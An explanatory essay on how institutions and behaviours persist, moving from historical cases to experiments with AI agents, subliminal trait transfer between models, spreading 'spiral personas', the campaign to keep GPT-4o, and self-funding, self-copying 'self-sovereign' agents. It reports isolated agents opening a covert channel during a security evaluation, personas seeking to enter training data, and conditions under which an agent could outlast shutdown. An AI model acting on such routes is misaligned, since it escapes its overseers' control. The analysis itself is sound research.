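The Habsburg study comes closest to showing a surviving institution. People near the empire's old border may still share expectations about how officials behave. If citizens expect honest officials, they are less likely to offer bribes and more likely to complain when someone demands one, which gives new officials a reason to stay honest. The slave trade left no such institution, but the distrust it may have created could also sustain itself if parents teach it to their children and low trust keeps incomes down. In the Kuba case, a norm has stayed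 weak, which is an effect of the old state rather than a continuation of it.

The difference affects what would end the effect. A government could build the missing roads once, and they would help farmers as long as someone maintained them. But if it dismissed every corrupt official in a town where people expect to pay bribes, the replacements might soon take them too.

A case from the Baltic shows how easy it is to mistake a consequence of the past for a practice that has survived. After 1945, the Soviet Union expelled the remaining Germans from Königsberg, renamed the city Kaliningrad and brought in new residents. Michael Fritsch and colleagues found that the industries with the most self-employment in 1925 still tended to have the most in 2010. They suggested that the newcomers had become aware of the area's potential for small business and passed this awareness on to their children. Voth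 thinks geography and the old factories, many of which the Soviets repaired, are a more likely explanation. The new residents had hardly met the people they replaced, so they had little chance to learn from them.

Some of these effects last much longer than others. Voth reports that the attitudes of young eastern Germans are moving towards those in the west, slowly enough that convergence should take one or two generations. Towns can stay in poor locations for much longer. Many Roman towns in France survived the end of the empire and stayed where they were, even when better sites were available. Roman Britain's towns collapsed, and the medieval towns that followed were more likely to have good access to rivers or the sea.

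An effect can also seem to end and then return. Ottoman armies burned and looted Austrian towns during their advances on Vienna in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and some towns still commemorate the attacks in street names and coats of arms. During the twentieth century, these towns were no more right-wing than others. In 2005, the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkey joining the European Union, and its support rose most in the places the Ottomans had attacked.

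## Do practices survive turnover among AI agents?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. Researchers can remove every agent from a group and see what happens next, which historians can't do with the people in an institution. Researchers can also start a new agent with an empty memory, control exactly what it inherits and repeat the test dozens of times.

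Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of eight agents that write software together in *RELIC*. Such teams often struggle to combine their work. For example, one agent might change a shared part of the program while another keeps building on the old version. In the Relic system, an agent can propose a rule in response to repeated failures. If the proposal passes a set of checks and is approved, Relic builds it into the software that runs the team.

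In one run, an agent proposed at step 12 of 336 that nobody should approve a change to a shared interface without checking it against the written specification and current test results. The team adopted the rule at step 21 and amended it twice, and Relic recorded 419 uses of it by the end. Across 60 runs with two models, agents proposed 497 rules, and 280 of them came into sustained use.

### What do inherited rules add?

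Du and colleagues tested whether such rules can help agents who had no part in writing them. They gave new teams ten software projects, with three runs of each. The new agents inherited no memories, messages or code. Some teams inherited no rules, some received six rules as text, and others received the same text plus software that enforced the rules. No team could add or revise rules during the test.

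The programs showed the correct behaviour in 25.4% of test cases when the team had no inherited rules, 34.6% when it had the rules as text and 41.2% when the rules were built into the software. Software can enforce a rule whenever an agent attempts the action it covers, for example by refusing to merge a change that no other agent has reviewed, whereas a written rule helps only if the newcomer applies it at the right moment. Building the rules in added 6.5 percentage points to the effect of the text, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6, so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

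Written rules may have been at a disadvantage in Relic because they reach only the language model, which mainly writes the code and messages. A fixed scoring program makes most routine choices about what each agent does next, and built-in rules change its scores. Agents that rely on a language model for every decision might benefit more from written rules.

The researchers also chose the six rules themselves, drawing on concerns that recurred in earlier runs. They then reworded the rules and removed anything the software couldn't check. So the test shows that a good set of rules can help newcomers, but not that a team left to itself would pass on its good rules and drop its bad ones. A built-in rule, like Microsoft's calendar repair tool, also depends on someone continuing to run the software.

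### How chains of agents lose knowledge

Relic's newcomers inherited rules that someone had already worked out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested what happens when agents have to pass on knowledge they are still acquiring. The experiment used 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The agent has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, and work out the order in which to press the buttons. Each attempt, or life, earns up to five marks. The starting position changes between lives, but the rules stay the same.

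Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain left its successor a note of up to 300 characters. That is enough space, because an agent given a well-written 300-character statement of the rules nearly always succeeds. But all six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life. For the other two, it did about as well as a single agent on its third life or earlier.

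Two further chains showed where the knowledge was lost. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in lives five to eight, on the ten worlds where its chain lost most.

| Who plays | What the player knows of earlier lives | What the note's writer can see | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent each time | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A new agent each time | A 300-character note | The full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
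| A new agent each time | The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| The same agent throughout | Its own memory | No note | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did not lower scores, since newcomers with the full record did as well as the agent that had lived through it. In the worlds with the largest losses, condensing the record into one note lowered scores by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous one lowered them by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. In those worlds, rewriting from note to note accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model that was also worse at summarising a full record. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 marks over the chain of notes and regained 0.39 when the writers could see the full record.

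Notes written from earlier notes did worst because they leave out observations that nobody has yet understood. Suppose the first agent sees a lamp blink, doesn't realise it matters and leaves it out of the note. The fourth agent sees the lamp shining steadily when a different dial setting works. Anyone who compared the two agents' experiences could work out what the lamp means, but the fourth agent has no record of the blinking. Asking writers to revise the inherited note or list what was still uncertain made little difference. Longer notes did help, probably because they had room for unexplained observations.

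The chains were better at keeping knowledge than at adding to it. If one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time. If a fact was missing, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. With these rates, the earlier formula for imperfect copying gives a long-run share of 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56% of the facts. The actual notes levelled off at about 50%.

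*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Agents that could keep records of individual episodes did better than agents that had to condense them repeatedly.

Liu's results are compatible with Relic's. In the worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing. It is easy to hand on a finished rule and lose the evidence that might lead someone to improve or abandon it. The successors in these chains were also copies of the same model, so changing the agent was much less disruptive than replacing an employee with someone who has different habits and abilities.

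### Learning from colleagues and from the dead

Agents can also learn a practice by watching it. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated an imaginary alien. One agent could see the symptoms, the other had the instructions, and every character they sent used up time. Pairs that could talk between rounds invented codes. In one code, "@L12gA" stood for a full sentence about sounding a gentle tone for 12 seconds.

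After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent that saw the symptoms. The newcomer could read up to ten rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better when they had seen more rounds, and they often asked their partner what a term meant. The results varied widely. After the replacement, the success rate rose from 85% to as high as 97% with one GPT-5.4 pair's code, but fell from 94% to 55% at best with one Claude Opus 4.7 pair's code. A weaker model that couldn't invent a code could sometimes learn one. But one of the code's inventors always stayed to answer questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a code would survive the loss of both.

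*TerraLingua* (2026) went further by repeatedly replacing all its agents. They gathered food in a simulated world, created offspring and left texts that others could read and edit. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps, while a run could last 3,000. At step 2,603 of one run, an agent left a text ordering "all beings" to report to a command hub. Other agents answered with manifestos for independence, and at step 2,790 an agent again demanded obedience in a new text. By then every agent alive at step 2,603 had died, but the dispute continued.

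In a control condition, agents could write texts but not read them. They helped one another less and were more aggressive than agents in any other condition. Yet their populations lasted an average of 2,251 steps, compared with 1,671 in the main condition. The shared texts seem to have supported cooperation without making the group more durable. Each condition had only five runs, and a language model classified the behaviour.

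A text's content may matter as well as whether anyone can read it. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) simulated fifty years of technological change for firms that each relied on a written playbook of lessons. Three firms with playbooks about markets reinvented themselves at every transition. A fourth, whose playbook explained how to test business ideas, kept its name for six eras and changed its business only three times. Four firms are too few to show that the playbooks caused the difference.

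Practices can also change steadily as one generation advises the next. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents could donate to one another. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. The experiment can't establish that selection caused these trends, because each model might have tended to shift its strategies in one direction whenever it wrote new ones, much as each newcomer in the moving-light experiments gave a slightly lower estimate.

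### Can a majority last without memory?

A group can keep a position without notes or rules if its members follow the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of agents that each supported one of two opinions. At each step, they picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which one it supported. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, including its own previous answer.

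Their model, which they borrowed from the physics of magnets, predicts that the group will settle where

*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]

- *m* is the balance of opinion, meaning the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. It is 1 if all of them hold the first, 0 if they are evenly split and −1 if all of them hold the second.
- *h* is the agents' own leaning. A positive value favours the first opinion.
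- *β* is the strength of conformity. If it is zero, agents choose at random.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1, which keeps *m* within its possible range.

The equation has *m* on both sides because the agents respond to the majority formed by their own answers. The group has settled when the balance of answers the agents see leads them to answer in the same balance.

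Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split will then choose the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group starts with the second opinion, *m* is −0.8. The right-hand side is tanh(−1.2), or about −0.83, so the majority grows even though it goes against the agents' own leaning, and settles at about 94%. If *h* is 0.4 instead, the right-hand side is tanh(−0.8), or about −0.66, so the majority shrinks, and eventually nearly all the agents hold the first opinion.

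An opposed majority can last only if *β* is greater than 1 and the leaning is smaller than

√(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*)) / *β*

where artanh is the reverse of tanh. When *β* is 2, this comes to 0.71 − 0.44, or about 0.27.

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political but some as trivial as tea and coffee. The curve behind the equation fitted almost all of them well. More than 60% of the pairs were within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The researchers then ran groups in which 95% of the agents started with the opinion opposite to their own leaning, and the limit correctly separated the majorities that lasted from those that collapsed.

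The researchers also tested whether a temporary influence could have a lasting effect. They added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them after the group had responded. On one political question, the group adopted the new opinion and kept it after the removal, but on a question about energy sources it returned to its original view. The first result is hysteresis, as in Tirole's model of corruption. No agent remembered the temporary influence, but its effect persisted through the opinions the agents showed one another.

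People's estimates of the moving light, by contrast, drifted back towards normal after the planted participants left. The results may differ partly because a person could shift an estimate by an inch, whereas an agent had to either keep the majority's opinion or reject it.

De Marzo and colleagues call an opposed majority "misaligned", which in the experiment means only that the group's choice differs from the one it would have made if it had started evenly split. Agents saw no arguments or evidence, so they had little to go on except their own leaning and the majority.

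The researchers didn't replace any ordinary members. But the agents had no memory, so a new copy of the same model would choose the same way as the old one. Gradually replacing members with copies should therefore leave the majority in place, though newcomers running a model with a stronger leaning could end it.

### Did the agents already know the game?

Conventions can form even if no agent sees the whole group. In a 2025 experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, agents met in pairs and scored points if they chose the same name. Whole groups agreed on one name without central coordination. The groups settled on some names more often than others even when the individual agents had shown no preference, and a committed minority could get a group to replace an established name.

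Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the known result, a problem called data leakage. They also thought agreement was trivial, because an agent keeps using the name that worked most recently.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the models described the game as having a single partner, where the best strategy is to repeat the first name that works. If the agents had rigidly followed that strategy, different pairs would have stuck to different names and the group would never have agreed. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B also sometimes abandoned an established name without any outside pressure, which is hard to explain if they were following a memorised strategy.

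The reply convincingly addresses the claim that the agents were repeating a known ending. It doesn't rule out that they had learned how to coordinate from human writing, and it accepts that prior knowledge might make repeating a successful name seem sensible. The Llama result also shows that a convention can collapse by itself if the model is strongly biased towards another one.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) describes a similar game in which 16 agents could interact only with their neighbours in a network. In decentralised networks, groups with longer memories took longer to settle on a convention. In centralised networks, they settled sooner, but often on several local conventions instead of a shared one.

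### Agreements that depend on memory

Memory seems essential for agreements that rest on favours and reputation. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents had separate tasks and deadlines but shared one computer for running their programs. They bid for time on it, exchanged private messages and voted on the order. Agents returned favours even when doing so put them at a disadvantage, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Their instructions made bids the main criterion, but agents running recent models added rules of their own. One proposed settling ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule.

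When agents running GLM-5.3 kept their memories, reciprocity appeared in 18% of rounds and coalitions in 27%. Without memory, both fell to zero. Some of this drop was inevitable, because an agent can't knowingly return a favour it has forgotten. The reported comparison also covers only one model.

Simpler rules, such as letting the shortest job go first, were common even in models that showed no reciprocity. The models had probably learned these rules in training, in which case a newcomer would already know them, much as law firms' recruits had learned the profession's habits at law school. An agreement between two particular agents is easier to lose when one of them is replaced, because the replacement wouldn't have learned it in training.

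Some agreements broke down even though the agents remembered them, and alliances formed early in a run could dissolve into bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their design may have contributed, because the reports agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that hadn't completed the task. The researchers leave the effect of newcomers to future work.

### Which studies replaced anyone?

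Only some of these experiments are tests of turnover. The others show whether a practice survives the loss of an influence or of memory.

| Study | What the experiment removed or replaced | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The whole team, once | Six rules that the researchers had selected |
| Liu | The only player, seven times | A note or the full record |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | One of two agents, once | The partner and examples of the code |
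| *TerraLingua* | Every agent, repeatedly | Texts and younger agents |
| De Marzo and colleagues | A temporary influence, but no ordinary member | The group's current opinions |
| Kumar and colleagues | Memory of earlier rounds, but no member | The same agents and the bidding system |

Even where members did change, the results may not apply to human institutions. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, notes that agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured, while many human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations. For the same reason, we can't assume that a practice will survive among AI agents because a similar one survived among people.

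Researchers may also mistake a shared habit for a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a norm requires expectations about what others do and what they ought to do, which behaviour alone can't reveal. If ten copies of a model all let the shortest job go first, they may be following a norm or simply have the same habit. Researchers could test this by adding an agent that behaves differently and seeing whether the others try to correct it.

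The artificial tasks further limit the conclusions. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent assessments that found language-model agents inconsistent and biased in social simulations. Agents in De Marzo's groups also lose nothing by holding the wrong opinion, whereas a firm that keeps a bad practice loses money. Relic's software projects are closer to real work and provide the best evidence that inherited rules can improve newcomers' work.

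Agents also form conventions outside such experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages during a security evaluation. According to Kumar and colleagues, the agents invented conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage shared files and pressed one another to keep commitments. But accounts written afterwards can't establish what sustained those conventions, or whether new agents would have kept them.

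None of the experiments tested independence from the people running them. In *TerraLingua* the agents created their own successors, but the researchers still supplied the model and the computers, and the agents had no way to pay for either.

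## How can an AI system's behaviour outlast its developer?

Outside a laboratory, an AI system's behaviour can outlast its developer only if someone copies whatever produces that behaviour and pays to run the copy. The developers of later models may do this for their own reasons, sometimes without knowing what they have copied. Users may preserve a chatbot's character because they have grown attached to it. In principle, an AI agent could also earn enough to pay for its own computers.

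### Open weights

OpenAI has not published the parameters of GPT-4o, a model it launched in May 2024, so it can end public access whenever it chooses. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up that power, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Each copy keeps behaving the same way for as long as its owner runs it, whereas no human organisation passes on its practices so exactly.

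Owners can also change their copies by fine-tuning them, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples, often by adding a few extra parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, needed only the published files to fine-tune copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 until they favoured particular animals. A modified copy may keep the original's name and most of its abilities but lose the behaviour its developer cared about most, such as refusing to help with a crime.

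Open weights therefore replace dependence on the developer with dependence on users, who may all abandon the model when a better one appears.

### What can a new model inherit from an old one?

Behaviour can also pass to a model with different parameters. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Developers often use it to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. A developer can save the teacher's text and train on it years after the teacher is no longer available. Some of this copying is accidental, because the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots. This is probably why several later assistants have wrongly told users that they were ChatGPT.

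In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait from it, even when the output seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the answers to remove any reference to owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy named owls more often than it had before the training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen 2.5 among those that showed the effect.

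Cloud and colleagues found transfer only when the student and teacher started from the same base model, with the same parameters.

A toy model shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose a model has two adjustable parameters, *u* and *v*. Its tendency to write the number 7 is 2*u* + *v*, and its tendency to name owls is *u*. Someone raises the teacher's *u* by 1 to make it name owls more often, which also raises its tendency to write 7 by 2. A student with the original parameters then learns to write 7 as often as the teacher does. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so *u* rises twice as much as *v*. The student matches the teacher once *u* has risen by 0.8 and *v* by 0.4, because

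2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2

The student now has 80% of the teacher's extra tendency to name owls, although it was trained only on numbers. In a model with a different starting point, other parameters might control the number 7, and copying the teacher's numbers could leave *u* unchanged.

Blank and colleagues looked for the equivalent of *u* in real models. As a model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts those numbers, on average, in a particular direction, which researchers call a steering vector. When Blank and colleagues removed this shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added the shift directly, the student still acquired the preference.

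This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector to Qwen 2.5 never made it choose the animal, and no student learned to prefer those animals either.

### How much do teacher and student need to share?

Later developers often start from a new base model, so inherited behaviour would be short-lived if inheritance required a shared one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether it does, using Pythia, a family of small open models. Some of these models differ only in the order of their training data. Others were supposed to differ in their starting parameters, but Tang and colleagues found that they did not, so they retrained two models for a proper comparison.

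They compared each student with control students, whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the chosen animal, and how much those students had gained. The last column covers only these more successful students, so the typical gain across all students was smaller.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
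|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The weak effects are unlikely to be due to chance. When both the starting parameters and the data order differed, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586.

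Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The student writes text, and the teacher supplies the probability of every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This method needs a working teacher, which anyone could run if its weights were open, whereas a developer can train on saved text after the teacher is no longer available.

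Removing every mention of a trait from the training text may not stop the trait from passing to the model trained on it. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced all the teacher model's numbers with random ones that appeared at the same frequencies. Training on these sequences still transferred between 40% and 92% of the preference in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Model families seem to differ in how they encode a preference in numbers.

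Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls it apparently brittle. Blank and colleagues saw it only when they trained a small set of added parameters, while Tang and colleagues also saw it when they trained the whole model. The strongest evidence for transfer between different models comes from small models and involves harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. Researchers trained some of these student models for so long that their general language ability got worse.

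Most of these studies also cover only one step from teacher to student, and a trait would have to survive many steps to long outlast its developer. If each student acquires 80% of its teacher's extra preference, as in the toy model, about a third of the original preference is left after five generations and about a tenth after ten. A developer who switched to an unrelated base model could remove most of it in one step. Later developers fund the training that passes on the trait, and they can stop this by choosing different data or a different base model, although they may not know the trait is there.

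### Personas that users carry between models

Users can copy a chatbot's persona, the character it presents in conversation, without access to its parameters. A few paragraphs of description are often enough to make another model adopt the persona.

In 2025, Adele Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts for people whose chatbots seemed to have drawn them into unusual projects. A typical user announced that an AI had "awakened", then began posting the AI's long manifestos. Lopez called these AI characters "spiral personas" because they wrote so often about spirals, along with recursion and AI consciousness. She found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sudden increase that April. Most cases began with GPT-4o.

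The users spread two kinds of text. "Seeds" were prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores" were records of one particular persona, so that it could continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. The users paid for subscriptions and gave their time, while AI companies ran the models. A persona that moved from ChatGPT to a rival service depended on that service instead of OpenAI.

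The growth in cases doesn't show that the personas reproduced themselves, because GPT-4o also produced them without any seed. Suppose the model starts 100 new cases a month, and every two cases lead to one new case the next month before their users lose interest. The number of cases settles at 200. If the company withdraws the model, the number falls to 100, then 50, then 25. GPT-4o is like the designer whose effort keeps a dependent practice going. The personas would be self-reproducing only if each case led, on average, to at least one more.

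Lopez saw the phenomenon decline in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and only about half of the tracked cases were still active when checked that December. This suggests that the personas depended heavily on the model, but the evidence is imperfect because OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and nobody was counting new cases systematically.

### Do personas aim to spread?

Some of the personas wrote openly about getting their text into training data to reach future models. Lopez considered several explanations, including that the personas were sincere, that they spread by accident and that they were trying to take control. She thought it most likely that human-like and mostly well-meaning personas had come to behave like parasites, which live at their hosts' expense without necessarily intending harm.

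A later analysis drew on parasitology and argued that what spreads is a pattern of text and behaviour, and that the persona is only a symptom of it, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. On this view, one can infer little about the pattern from what the persona seems to want. A chain letter has no wants, but it can spread for years because people copy the versions that persuade them to and throw the others away. Likewise, a persona that sincerely asks for friendship could belong to a pattern that harms its users, if those requests lead people to copy the pattern.

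Critics of the comparison point out that people do the copying, and that their reasons need explaining. Some users seem to have believed they were helping a fellow being in distress, and others enjoyed feeling chosen. Critics also object that AI companies make models by training them, so there may be no inheritance for selection to act on. On this account, training had rewarded GPT-4o for mystical talk because some users liked it, and the seeds had little effect.

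Similar themes can also arise independently. Some of Anthropic's Claude models drifted into spiritual language when two copies talked to each other, although the company had probably gathered their training data before the surge in spiral personas. If many models already tend towards these themes, a seed may only bring out that tendency, and two similar personas need not share an ancestor.

The parasitology analysis predicted that distinct strains would develop, each suited to one way of spreading. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. A persona that spread deliberately, by reasoning about its audience, might instead change its approach within a single conversation, without less successful versions having to die out first. To distinguish selection from deliberate spreading, researchers would need to trace which texts users copied from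 which, and check whether the versions that spread became more common.

There is very little evidence on how common the personas were. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. A total of 20,000 would have been about one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's daily users. She worked alone and by hand, and could see only people who posted in public. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI later estimated that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, but had not analysed any data.

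### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Many more people defended GPT-4o without adopting a persona of this kind. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 but restored it after users protested. In January 2026, the company explained that some paying users had needed more time to adapt their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

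The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* reports that, by the end, OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, and it could still represent hundreds of thousands of people. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model.

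Practical habits explain part of the resistance to GPT-4o's removal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found users who had learned the model's quirks and built their work around its answers, and who lost the benefit of that effort when it disappeared. The effort of relearning kept typists on QWERTY in the same way. Other users were attached to the model itself. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied nearly 1,500 posts from the week of the first removal. More than 33% described GPT-4o as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*.

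Wu collected 61,846 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. They included complaints about how OpenAI managed the change and accounts of what users had lost. The posts show why supporters objected but not how many users agreed with them, because people who were glad to see the model go had little reason to use the hashtag.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that the attachment itself was a safety problem, because a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If warmth makes users loyal and loyal users persuade a company to keep a warm model, the warmth helps to preserve itself, even if the model doesn't intend this. This loop wasn't enough to keep GPT-4o available, because OpenAI still ran the servers and made the final decision. The company also had reasons to retire the model. Small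 notes that critics called it dangerously sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users whatever the consequences, and that several wrongful-death lawsuits mentioned it.

The name GPT-4o also outlasted some of the model's behaviour. OpenAI withdrew one GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. From that September, ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation became emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until April 2026. Developers could still pay to use fixed early versions after that, but OpenAI had removed the version closest to the one people knew from ChatGPT. The Hans India reported that fans who tried what remained thought it a poor substitute.

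By October 2026 the campaign had begun asking OpenAI to publish the weights of models it no longer develops, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The supporter who proposed this asked for the finished model without the training data or methods, and compared the request to wanting the dish but not the recipe. However loyal they are, users can't preserve a closed model without its weights. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will end developers' access in January 2027.

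### Could an agent pay for itself?

An AI agent that earned enough to pay its own running costs would not need a loyal user or a company willing to keep it running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs, and plans and acts online without continuing human involvement. The paper describes four levels of independence.

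| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using accounts and computers that a person provides | That person ends the program or withdraws access |
| 2. Self-funded | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | The company that hosts it shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3. Persistent | Set up copies of itself on other computers | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear, or its work stops paying |
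| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and adopt changes to its own methods and code | No single person or organisation could do so |

Level 2 requires expected income to be at least as high as running costs:

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(server) + *C*(fees) + *C*(retries)

*R* is the agent's income over some period, *E*[*R*] is the expected, or average, income, and each *C* is a cost over the same period. The last cost is for work the agent has to repeat after a mistake.

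Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops. It sells 50 a week at $4 each and earns $200. Each week it spends $90 on the model, $20 on tools, $30 on a server, $10 on payment fees and $30 on repeated work, a total of $180, which leaves a profit of $20. If competition pushes the price down to $3, it loses $30 a week, and savings of $120 run out in four weeks.

An agent with uneven income can run out of money even if it meets the condition on average. Suppose it earns $400 in half of all weeks and nothing in the rest. Its average income is still $200, but if it starts with $120 in savings, there is an even chance that it can't pay its bills in the first week. A business run by people might borrow or ask its landlord to wait, which would be harder for a program without a legal identity.

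Level 3 requires new copies to appear faster than old ones disappear:

*λ*(new copies) > *λ*(removals)

Here *λ* is the average rate per existing copy. Suppose hosts remove 10% of copies a month and the running copies create new ones at a rate of 12% a month. The number of copies then grows on average, but if the events are random and independent, a line that begins with a single copy has a 10/12, or 83%, chance of eventually dying out, since a host may well remove the first copy before it has made another. Starting with 20 copies would reduce the chance to about 3%, but only if nothing threatened them all at once. Copies that relied on the same model or payment service could all stop because of one company's decision.

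The two conditions can also work against each other, because copying an agent doesn't create more customers for it. If shops spend $1,000 a week on product descriptions and each copy costs $180 a week to run, five copies sharing the work equally can cover their costs. A sixth would raise the total cost to $1,080, and all six would lose money.

### How near are self-funding agents?

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility" and argue that most of the parts already exist. Their clearest example of earnings is an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. The difference between these figures isn't a profit, because they describe different systems and leave out servers, tools and fees. The earnings figure also covers only one week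 and comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder.

Qu and colleagues cite benchmarks in which agents completed freelance work worth more than it cost them to do, but they acknowledge that each test covers a single isolated task. An agent that had to support itself would need, month after month, to find customers, win their trust, collect payment and deal with complaints.

In March 2026, Qu and colleagues listed several other obstacles. Websites may ban automated accounts or ask for proof of identity. Dishonest users can trick an agent into giving away its money by hiding instructions in text it reads. Prices and platform rules also change, and an agent that revises its own methods may make those methods worse. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so adapting may already be easier. Greater skill helps less with the identity problem, because a platform can ban an agent for being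 automated however good its work is.

It is unclear who would want to release such an agent, since most people who build a profitable program want the profit. Qu and colleagues therefore expect the first profitable agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their earnings. A developer who controls a shared wallet can also stop the agent by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues argue that some people would still give up control, as an experiment or out of conviction, and compare this to the early days of Bitcoin. They add that cloud companies and governments could make such agents rare but could not prevent them entirely.

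That reply supports a weaker claim than the original one. It shows that a self-sovereign agent is possible, and perhaps that someone will try to make one. The evidence on earnings doesn't yet show that an agent can reach level 2 and stay there without help.

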